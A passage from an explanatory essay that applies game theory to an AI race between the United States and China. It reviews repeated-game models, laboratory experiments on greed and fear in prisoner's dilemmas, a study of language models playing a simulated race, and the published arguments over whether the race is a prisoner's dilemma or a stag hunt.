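The unravelling also depends on both states knowing when greed will become too large. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, but now with δ = 0.6, a breakthrough could arrive in any round and make racing irresistible from then on. If both states see the breakthrough before they choose, they can sustain restraint until it happens, provided its chance of arriving is no more than about 44% per round. A breakthrough that could come at any time may therefore damage an agreement less than one with a known date.

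### When a lead carries over

The stag hunts in rounds 1 and 2 protect restraint only if each round starts afresh. In AI, a state that races for a year may still be ahead years later. Suppose that racing alone in one round earns a state an extra 0.5 in every later round, because its rival never catches up. At δ = 0.4, this lead has a present value of about 0.33. In round 2, racing against a restrained rival lowers a state's immediate payoff by only 0.25, so the lead makes racing the better choice. Restraint survives in round 1, where the immediate loss is 0.75. If the lead were worth 1.2 per round, its present value would be 0.8, and the states would race from the start.

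A state that knows a race is coming thus has a reason to start early, even while the current round's payoffs are still those of a stag hunt. Its rival has the same reason, and falling behind now would also hurt a state in later rounds, so a lasting lead raises fear as well as greed. Whether states are still in a stag hunt depends partly on what they expect to gain later from racing now.

### When the current round is worth more than usual

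Stakes can also jump temporarily. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied firms that keep their prices high by tacit agreement. The firms are often more tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, because they can win more sales immediately. To preserve the agreement, they settle for lower prices and profits during the boom, so that each has less to gain from cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner considered this consistent with the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s and the car industry in the 1950s.

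The same thing can happen to two states. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and δ = 0.5, a state that races gains 1 now and loses 2 in later payoffs, after discounting. If all the payoffs triple for one round, the gain rises to 3 and the loss stays at 2, so restraint fails in that round. If they triple permanently, the gain is 3 and the loss is 6, so restraint holds.

AI might produce such a moment if both states believed the next few months would decide who leads. An agreement that worked in ordinary times could then be too strict to survive. A milder limit might last if the states had less to gain by breaking it, but for AI it might also give up much of the safety the agreement was meant to provide.

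### AGI as the last round

In the extreme case, no rounds follow the current one. In the multi-round version of their RAND model, Abraham and colleagues assume that the game ends when AGI arrives, which happens with a fixed probability, q, in each round. If AGI arrives, the states get the payoffs of the one-shot game, including the shared accident cost, c, if either is racing. If it doesn't, they get an interim payoff from their progress so far and play another round.

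Suppose first that the interim payoffs are all zero. Under grim trigger, their condition for restraint then simplifies to

c > q × racing edge

In the one-shot game, restraint could hold only if the accident cost, c, exceeded the whole racing edge. In the repeated game, a state that breaks the agreement has an edge only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, which has probability q, while the danger lasts as long as the race does. The earlier prisoner's dilemma had a first-mover advantage of 12, a racing edge of 2.4 and an accident cost of 2. When that game is repeated, restraint can hold as long as q is below 83%. If q is 10%, restraint can hold until the racing edge reaches 20, which would take a first-mover advantage of 100.

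Interim payoffs can strengthen this result or reverse it. Abraham and colleagues emphasize that if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, restraint can last if mutual restraint yields higher payoffs in the meantime than a mutual race. But faster development may well bring more revenue and military capability before AGI arrives. If q is 10%, the states can expect nine rounds without AGI. Suppose that racing raises a state's payoff by 0.2 in each of those rounds, whatever its rival does. The total, 1.8, nearly cancels the accident cost of 2, and the condition for restraint fails.

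The model probably makes restraint look too easy, because a lead doesn't carry over from one round to the next. Each state's chance of coming first depends only on what the two states do in the round when AGI arrives. If a state could raise its chance to 70% for good by racing for one round while the other held back, it would have the full racing edge whenever AGI came. Restraint would then have to meet the one-shot condition again, and with an edge of 2.4 and an accident cost of 2 it would fail.

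The assumption that q is fixed also matters. Abraham and colleagues note that this probability might change as knowledge accumulates. If the states knew which round would be the last, a prisoner's dilemma in that round would lead them to abandon restraint in all the earlier ones.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh include the carried-over lead in their model. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a lead lasts until the other firm catches up. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

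A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. A firm races if it develops at full speed and paces if it keeps level with the safety threshold. The "effective hazard" summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, the effective hazard is that risk per unit of time.

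Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, with boundaries at (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one of their examples α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which gives:

| Effective hazard | What is stable | Closest one-shot game |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | only racing | deadlock |
| 0.5 to 1 | racing and pacing | stag hunt |
| above 1 | only pacing | harmony |

The lower boundary comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing makes both firms' capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, which raises each firm's profit at a rate of (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this rate, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants an agreement. The upper boundary applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. Slowing down costs the firm (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress doesn't change. If the hazard is above this rate, the firm benefits from slowing down for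 a while even though its rival keeps racing.

None of the regions is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm sees at once when the other speeds up and can match it, so neither can build a lead unobserved.

In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that is slightly ahead when the effective hazard is 0.9. If it races, its expected payoff is 0.345 per unit of its current profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up and the race then resumes, it gets 0.340. By the same calculation, it would get about 0.370 if it slowed down and both firms paced once they were level. The firm should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to pace too.

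Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the boundaries to 0.2 and 0.4, which leaves only pacing. Patience favours pacing when the risk grows with distance from the threshold, because the worst dangers of racing then come late.

Higher stakes can make pacing either harder or easier to sustain. If a firm's own progress becomes more profitable, so that α rises to 2.5, the boundaries move up to 0.75 and 1.25, and firms can no longer sustain pacing at a constant hazard of 0.6. If a rival's progress becomes more harmful, so that β rises to 1.5, the lower boundary drops to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1. Pacing then becomes possible at lower hazards because a mutual race is less profitable, but racing remains an equilibrium wherever it was one before.

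Firms can also wait so long that pausing is no longer worthwhile for them. Capabilities above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so firms that pause give up growth while still risking disaster. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's discount rate of 3, two equally capable firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. One unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

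Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing firms and say only that they think the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". In the model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. They note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the losses to society, as a government presumably would. A government might also care more than a firm does about its position relative to its rival.

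### Hidden capabilities

AI developers often have more capable models in-house than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the capability, and it produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races through the lag gains a lead equal to the lag times 1 − g. The rival can race too once it finds out, but the lead never closes because both firms are then moving at full speed.

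At a low hazard, the firms won't pace however short the lag is. At a high hazard, they can pace however long it is. In between, the lag decides. With a constant hazard and the same values as before, the model's formulas give these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

Secrecy thus restores the temptation to break away that instant observation removed. At a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of 0.5, each firm would still earn more if both paced than if both raced, but each could earn even more by secretly breaking away, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator with access to their unreleased models.

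## What experiments show about greed, fear and the size of the stakes

Many people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, even with anonymous strangers, and how many do so depends on the payoffs. If players cared only about money, greed and fear should make no difference in these games, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does.

One possible reason is that people care about more than money. Take the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, now in dollars. Suppose a player would give up $2 to avoid feeling bad about exploiting a cooperator. T is then worth only $3 to this player, which turns the game into the stag hunt of the first matrix. The player should cooperate if at least two-thirds confident that the other player will. Raising T to $7 would put the same player in a prisoner's dilemma, while lowering S would only increase the trust needed. So we can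 learn about both games from experiments in which the dollar payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

### Changing one payoff at a time

Experimenters can change greed (T − R) without changing fear (P − S) by raising T, and can change only fear by lowering S. Changing R or P is less informative because it also changes the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection (R − P). Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* that several earlier experiments have this problem. Cooperation rose with R in one experiment and fell as P rose in another, but neither result shows which difference people were responding to.

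The experiment in *Cooperation in PD Games* avoided the problem by combining high and low values of T and S in four games with the same R and P. Greed had a larger effect on cooperation than fear did. Participants were also more likely to cooperate if they had reached the best outcome in earlier coordination games, especially if they had played those games with the same partner throughout.

Participants in that experiment learned the result of each game before playing the next, so a bad experience could affect later choices. Gächter and colleagues removed this feedback. In their study, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played eight games, all with R fixed at 500 points. Another 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers each played only one of them.

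The table shows the average change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, across the four pairs of games that differ only in the way described.

| Change in the payoffs | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| T rises from 600 to 800, so greed rises from 100 to 300 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| S falls, so fear rises by 70 or 140 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
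| P and S double, so fear doubles and R − P falls from 300 to 100 | −10 | −5 | −8 |

When people played all eight games, more greed (a higher T) clearly reduced cooperation. Lowering S had no statistically significant effect in any sample. But T rose by more than S fell, so the table makes the gap between their effects look larger than it is. For every 100 points of change in the eight-game samples, raising T reduced cooperation by about 4 to 5 percentage points, and lowering S reduced it by about 2 to 3. This still suggests that greed mattered more.

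The effect of greed vanished when each person played only one game. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people who play several games may notice the changes more, or may think that the researchers expect them to react. Governments can watch the stakes of AI change over time, so the eight-game version may be the closer parallel. The one-game version also has a weakness, because most participants seem to have expected the other player to choose whichever option was labeled A, regardless of the payoffs. People who paid little attention to the payoffs would hardly have reacted to a change in T.

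Even in the eight-game version, many choices are hard to explain. About 31% of the students cooperated at least once in a game with a high T but defected in the otherwise identical game with a low T.

Participants also estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate. Those who gave higher estimates were much more likely to cooperate themselves, which is how players in a stag hunt should behave. A higher T also lowered these estimates, which accounted for about a fifth of greed's total effect among the students. So greed can reduce cooperation partly by reducing trust, even among people who wouldn't have exploited a partner.

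### Four ways to measure fear

The last row of the table is open to two readings. Cooperation fell when P and S doubled, but this could be because fear grew or because mutual cooperation had less to offer. Gächter and colleagues favour the second reading, partly because of how they measure fear. They divide P − S by P, and this ratio stays the same when P and S both double. Other researchers divide P − S by something else. For the two games with T = 600 and the higher values of S, the measures compare as follows:

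| Measure of fear | P = 200, S = 90 | P = 400, S = 180 |
|---|---|---|
| P − S | 110 | 220 |
| (P − S) / P | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| (P − S) / (T − S) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| (P − S) / (R − P) | 0.37 | 2.20 |

Between these two games, cooperation fell from 49% to 38% among the students, from 59% to 50% among the online workers who played all eight games, and from 61% to 47% among those who played only one. Greed was 100 in both games. Fear rose considerably by every measure except the second and may explain part of the fall in cooperation.

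In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, 62 people played 15 games. Fear had no significant effect on cooperation when the researchers divided it by P, but a highly significant negative effect when they divided it by R − P. The 15 games did not vary the payoffs independently, so this isn't strong evidence that fear reduced cooperation. But it does show that a finding of no effect can depend on what fear is divided by.

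Another drawback of dividing by P is that adding 100 points to every payoff would lower the ratio in the first game from 0.55 to 0.37, even though a player would gain or lose just as much by defecting.

The economist Friederike Mengel used this ratio in a 2018 meta-study of 73 games in which people either played once or kept changing partners. She reached the opposite conclusion from *Cooperation in PD Games*. Cooperation was lower in games with more fear, while greed made no difference. For each 0.1 increase in the fear ratio, cooperation was about 2.6 percentage points lower.

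Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data. Some of the 73 games were not strictly prisoner's dilemmas, and in many others T + S was at least as large as 2R, so two players could earn at least as much in total when one exploited the other as when both cooperated. Among the 36 games with neither feature, an increase of 0.1 in the ratio went with a drop of only about 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. With so few games, however, the margin of error is wide enough to include Mengel's original estimate. The games also came from studies with different instructions and procedures. The reanalysis weakens her result but doesn't show that fear doesn't reduce cooperation.

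### When fear outweighs greed

Mantilla (2012), in *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, found a larger effect of fear by making fear much larger than usual. The 204 participants were students in Bogotá, who earned about $11 on average. In the main version of the experiment, each student played ten rounds of each of three games, either with one partner throughout or with a new partner in every round.

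In the first game, greed and fear were both 100 Colombian pesos. In the second, S fell from 500 to 100, which raised fear to 500. In the third, T rose instead, which raised greed. Raising fear reduced cooperation considerably more than raising greed did, whether or not the partners changed.

The large changes also affected the players' combined earnings. When T was very high, the pair earned the most if one player exploited the other, and partners who stayed together could profit by taking turns exploiting each other. When S was very low, exploitation was the worst outcome for both the pair and the victim. If people care about combined earnings, a low S should discourage cooperation more than a high T does. Gächter and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar explanation for Mengel's result.

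In an AI race, a state that fell behind alone might lose far more than its rival gained, for example if it could no longer defend itself. Mantilla's second game would then be the closest match, and the mild effects of fear in the Nottingham experiment would be a poor guide.

Expectations also help to explain why the results differ. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, a player who defects can expect to gain

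p × greed + (1 − p) × fear

Greed therefore counts for more when p is above one half, and fear counts for more when it is below. Ng, Au and Lai (2024), in *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas*, illustrate this with two games:

| | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Gain from defecting at p = 0.8 | Gain from defecting at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
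| Game A | 35 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| Game B | 35 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 17 | 8 |

Rapoport's K-index is 0.17 for both games, so it predicts equal cooperation. But a player who trusts the other has less reason to defect in Game A than in Game B, and the reverse is true for a player who doesn't. Ng and colleagues call Game A the riskier one because the payoffs from cooperating vary more than those from defecting. By their formula, this happens exactly when fear is greater than greed.

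Three studies found that people's expectations about what others would do affected cooperation more in the riskier games. This was also true in groups of three to six people. In one of the studies, the researchers manipulated expectations instead of just asking about them. Asking alone can't show that expectations affect cooperation, because people who have already decided to cooperate may assume that others will do the same.

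Experiments will tend to find a large effect of greed when participants trust each other and a large effect of fear when they distrust each other, even if the payoffs are the same. If two governments each think the chance that the other will show restraint is below one half, they should respond more to an increase in fear than to an equal increase in greed.

Ng and colleagues also presented some of the games as losses. Subtracting 40 from every payoff in Game A makes the outcomes losses of 5, 10, 15 and 35 but leaves greed and fear unchanged. People cooperated less when they faced losses. If this applies to governments, describing AI as something a country could lose might discourage restraint even if the stakes were the same.

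### Larger jackpots

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves all the ratios above unchanged, so comparing games by these ratios cannot show whether people behave differently when more is at stake. Experimenters also rarely have enough money to test large stakes. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) uses a television game show, *Golden Balls*, whose producers supplied the money.

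At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot, J. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that contestant gets everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. This gives

T = J, R = J/2, P = 0, S = 0

Greed is therefore J/2 and fear is zero. A contestant who expects the other to steal gets nothing whether they split or steal, so stealing offers no protection.

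Doubling the jackpot doubles every payoff, which should make no difference to contestants who care only about money but can matter to those who also dislike cheating someone on television. Suppose one contestant dislikes cheating as much as losing $5,000. Stealing from a partner who splits is then worth J/2 − 5,000 more than splitting, which is negative for a jackpot of $8,000 and positive for one of $20,000. The dislike of cheating works like the fixed bonus in the earlier example with k, which kept greed negative only while the stakes were low.

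The jackpots averaged over $20,000. Van den Assem and colleagues found that contestants cooperated surprisingly often when the jackpot was small for the show, even if it would have been a lot of money anywhere else. They call this the "big peanuts" phenomenon. It fits the idea that larger stakes can outweigh a fixed reluctance to cheat, but it also suggests that people judge the stakes by comparing them with what they might have been.

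Even so, many contestants cooperated. *How much is convenient to defect?* (2014) cites a separate study by Darai and Grätz, which found that players of a game with these rules split 54.5% of the time. The players had about 30 seconds to talk before choosing, which may have helped them cooperate.

Van den Assem and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that contestants who had reason to expect cooperation were not noticeably more likely to cooperate. The payoffs may explain this. With no fear, the expected gain from stealing is p × J/2, so it is largest when the other contestant seems trustworthy. This could cancel out a wish to repay trust with trust. In a stag hunt, by contrast, trust makes cooperating more attractive.

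Comparable tests that multiply all the payoffs of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt are hard to find. Gächter and colleagues cite two studies, one in the laboratory and one online, which suggest that results change little when the stakes are higher. But these studies used trust games and public goods games, in which people contribute to a shared fund. In their test of Kydd's two-round model, Yoder and Haynes varied the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's, so their results don't show how people react when all the stakes rise together.

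### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 340 people completed an online race. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

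In a single round, T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. This is deadlock, because both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe. At the end of the race, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportionally lower for a winner who had chosen Unsafe less often. The researchers set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90%.

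The researchers' formulas give the expected payoffs for players who choose the same option in every round. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Required trust | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | deadlock | no level is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
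| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

Between about 13% and 51%, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, but the researchers didn't test a risk in that range.

Participants reacted far less than these payoffs would suggest. Going from 60% to 90% reduces the required trust from 68% to 3%, but it made no detectable difference to how often participants chose Unsafe. This was the researchers' main preregistered comparison. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common at 10%, a condition they added after seeing the first results.

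The table leaves out the strategy of choosing Unsafe once and Safe in every other round. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, this wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe choice carries a risk of only 10%, so it yields about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Greed is therefore positive when a player can choose Unsafe just once, even though it is negative when the only alternative to staying safe is choosing Unsafe in every round. An agreement between states would have the same weakness if a small lead were enough to decide the race.

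Small-scale cheating doesn't fully explain the results either. Of the four simple strategies the researchers modelled, the best at a maximum risk of 90% is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. If both players used it, neither would ever choose Unsafe. The model matches real participants' behaviour only if it includes a lot of randomness in people's choices.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals' moves. After controlling for a player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This looks like stag hunt behaviour, but it could also be simple retaliation. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict their moves in the game.

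The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In one of the full statistical models, players who were a step further behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the model left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind had slightly lower estimated odds of choosing it again. The researchers found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, and they caution against reading them as causal.

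The setback also affected only the player who suffered it, so a player could avoid the danger altogether by losing the race. In the AI race models discussed earlier, an accident harms both states, so the experiment can't show how people respond to shared harm.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race and compared them with the human participants. These are the shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

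| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but similar averages can come from different patterns of play. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. Humans used all eleven, while most of the models kept to a few. For example, 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns.

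The rival's previous move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. After the researchers told it in one sentence to play a risk-tolerant executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

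Models may not always understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but could reconstruct the state of the race only 37% of the time and work out expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The larger models might do better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

Pham and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment that scaled the payoffs of games played by language models. Cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs, the model and the language of the instructions, and it sometimes moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Results like these from simulations are weak evidence about how real governments would behave.

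### From participants to governments

Cooperation in these experiments depends heavily on who is playing. The Nottingham students cooperated in 37% of their games and the online workers in 49%, although the payoffs were identical. *How much is convenient to defect?* describes another experiment in which two groups played the same prisoner's dilemma and cooperated 37% and 55% of the time. These gaps are as large as most of the effects of greed and fear. A cooperation rate from the laboratory therefore doesn't estimate how often states would restrain themselves. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to states, particularly if it appears in several groups of people.

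Governments are also groups, and in a long series of experiments, the psychologists Tim Wildschut, Chester Insko and their colleagues found that groups playing a prisoner's dilemma against other groups are usually more competitive than individuals playing against individuals. They attribute this partly to fear, because people expect a group to be less trustworthy than a single person, and partly to greed, because members of a group can encourage each other to pursue the group's advantage.

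Some people's reluctance to exploit others turns their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and belonging to a group may weaken that reluctance. The player in the opening example would have given up $2 to avoid feeling bad about cheating. If sharing the decision with colleagues reduced that amount to 50 cents, T would be worth 4.5, more than the 4 from mutual cooperation, and the player would defect. Experiments on individuals may therefore overstate how willing governments would be to refrain from exploiting a rival.

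In other ways, governments are better placed than the participants. Someone playing for a few pounds on a website may not bother to work out how a maximum risk of 90% changes the best strategy, while a government can assign analysts to the problem. Governments can also negotiate for months and inspect each other's facilities, whereas the participants in the AI race experiment could not communicate. Officials are also responsible for a whole country, so they may treat an accident that harms millions of people very differently from the loss of a £2 prize.

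## The dispute over which game the United States and China are playing

Most people in this dispute agree that the United States and China would both do better under mutual restraint than in a mutual race. They disagree about whether one country would do better still by racing while the other held back, which would mean T > R. Few of them put it that way, and many of their arguments are about P or S, whose values don't determine whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt as long as R > P > S.

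### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In a passage quoted in the 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he dismisses an international safety treaty as "fanciful". He argues that any government worried enough about AI to want a treaty would also see that a few months' delay could leave it permanently behind. He expects agreements to be very unstable because states would have a strong incentive to race ahead to superintelligence and would fear that others might do so first.

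That argument involves both greed, because breaking out of a treaty brings a large reward (a high T), and fear, because a country could be left behind for good (a low S). Only the high T would make this a prisoner's dilemma.

The same blog post responds to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media in 2026 against trying to stop AI progress by treaty. Ash points out that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, so rivals can deter each other by threatening to retaliate. Ash argues that building AGI and using it are the same act, and that a state that had not built AGI would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of an AI catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

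Most of this describes how bad S would be. It has some bearing on T as well, because the threat of retaliation makes a nuclear first strike unattractive, and a state that raced alone to AGI might not face that threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also expects each state to fear subjugation if it thinks the other is close to superintelligence, but he proposes mutual restraint and assurance, which make sense if the states are mainly afraid of each other.

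*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. The finding on repeated play is the opposite of the standard result, that the threat of future retaliation can sustain restraint.

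The last version of Root's model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. He finds that these could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. So even this case for a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much danger the model includes. The same is true of the model by Abraham and colleagues. Despite the study's title, their model becomes a stag hunt once the shared harm from an accident exceeds the advantage gained by racing.

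### How likely a disaster has to be

The blog post replies to Ash with a simple model. If neither state builds superintelligence, both get 0. If only one builds it, that state wins, and if both try, each has an even chance. The winner loses control of its AI with probability d, which is a disaster worth −D to both states. Otherwise, the winner gains W and the loser loses W. This gives

greed = (1 − d)W − dD

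fear = (1 − d)W

Greed turns negative once d is greater than W / (W + D). If a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, d has to exceed 50%, which is roughly Ash's figure. If it is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. With W = 1 and D = 9, the payoffs are:

| Chance of disaster (d) | T | R | P | S | Required trust | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | no level is enough | prisoner's dilemma |
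| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 100% | boundary |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | 44% | stag hunt |
| 50% | −4 | 0 | −4.5 | −5 | 11% | stag hunt |

The post also notes that the harm from losing the race doesn't affect the boundary between the two games. If that harm were 5 instead of 1, the game at d = 20% would still be a stag hunt, so Ash's warnings about losing don't establish a prisoner's dilemma. They do matter for trust, though, because the required level would rise from 44% to 71%.

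The paper calls an agreement "feasible" whenever the game is a stag hunt. But at a 10% chance of disaster, an agreement is barely feasible, because each state would have to be certain that the other would cooperate.

The model also sets R at zero, which treats a permanent pause as no loss. One reader replied that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who thought this way would see mutual restraint as a large loss, so d would have to be higher before the game became a stag hunt.

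### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises that they think the case for racing needs: that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed, and care above all about survival. They argue that these premises make a race extremely dangerous. A rival might attack to stop the project. The state might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their country.

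They conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and print this matrix:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman write that a state should defect if the other does. The matrix fits this only if the column player's payoff comes first, so that T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. Greed is then −8, fear is 1, and the required trust is 1/9, or about 11%. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, a state facing a defector would get 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Cooperation would then be best whatever the rival did, and the game would be harmony.

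They argue that verification could be "far from perfect" because the trust a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. This doesn't always hold. If S were −50 instead of 0, the gap between R and P would still be 9, but the required trust would be 51/59, or about 86%. A more dangerous race lowers the required trust only if S doesn't fall too far along with P.

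Their premises suggest that S should be very low, because they treat being at the mercy of an adversary as a worst-case outcome, as bad as human extinction. In one example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. Since those two outcomes are equally bad, the United States goes ahead. Restraint would be the better choice only if the chance of China going ahead were below 10%, so the required trust is 90%.

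The same reasoning gives the required trust for other levels of danger. Suppose racing ends in disaster with probability d, a state racing alone always wins, and being dominated is as bad as a disaster. In the last column, each state would have an even chance of winning if both raced.

| Chance that racing ends in disaster | Required trust if the state is sure to win | Required trust if the states are evenly matched |
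|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 11% |

Katzke and Futerman are right that a more dangerous race lowers the trust each state needs, because S is already at its minimum. But the 11% in their matrix corresponds to an 80% chance that racing ends in disaster. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and their argument supports weak verification only with a high estimate of the total danger.

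They also suggest that two states could build trust by showing each other that they are rational. Showing rationality isn't enough in a stag hunt, because a rational state will race if it expects its rival to.

### Does a decisive advantage also raise T?

The premise of a decisive advantage also seems to support the other side of the argument, because it makes winning more valuable. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that states want security rather than domination. Such a state gains nothing from ruling its rival in itself, so T stays low.

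But Glaser's point about states that want only security suggests that such a state might still want to race alone. Suppose an agreement would hold for now, but there is a 20% chance that the rival will later break out and dominate. If racing alone carries a 10% chance of disaster, it is the safer choice even against a rival that is currently restrained. Greed is then positive, and two states that think this way are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither wants to dominate the other. This may be the best way to read Aschenbrenner's claim that arms control would be unstable.

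Katzke and Futerman could answer that a decisive advantage makes racing alone more dangerous too. Losing control of an AI that can defeat every army is worse than losing control of a weaker one. They also think that only very rapid progress would produce such an advantage, which would leave less time to learn how to control the system. So their premise raises both the danger of racing alone and the danger of trusting an agreement. Whether T is above R depends on which danger is greater, and we can't tell that from the premise.

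Their point about the concentration of power is also hard to translate into payoffs. Most Americans would lose if a small group gained unchecked power. But the people who decide whether to race might expect to belong to that group, and their preferences determine the game.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt in three steps

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing and revise them one at a time. They use different letters for the four outcomes. Because they ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, the required trust below is an illustration, not their claim.

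| Argument | T | R | P | S | Required trust | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | no level is enough | prisoner's dilemma |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | no level is enough | prisoner's dilemma |
| A lead is less likely to be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% | boundary |
| Cooperation has more to offer | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% | stag hunt |

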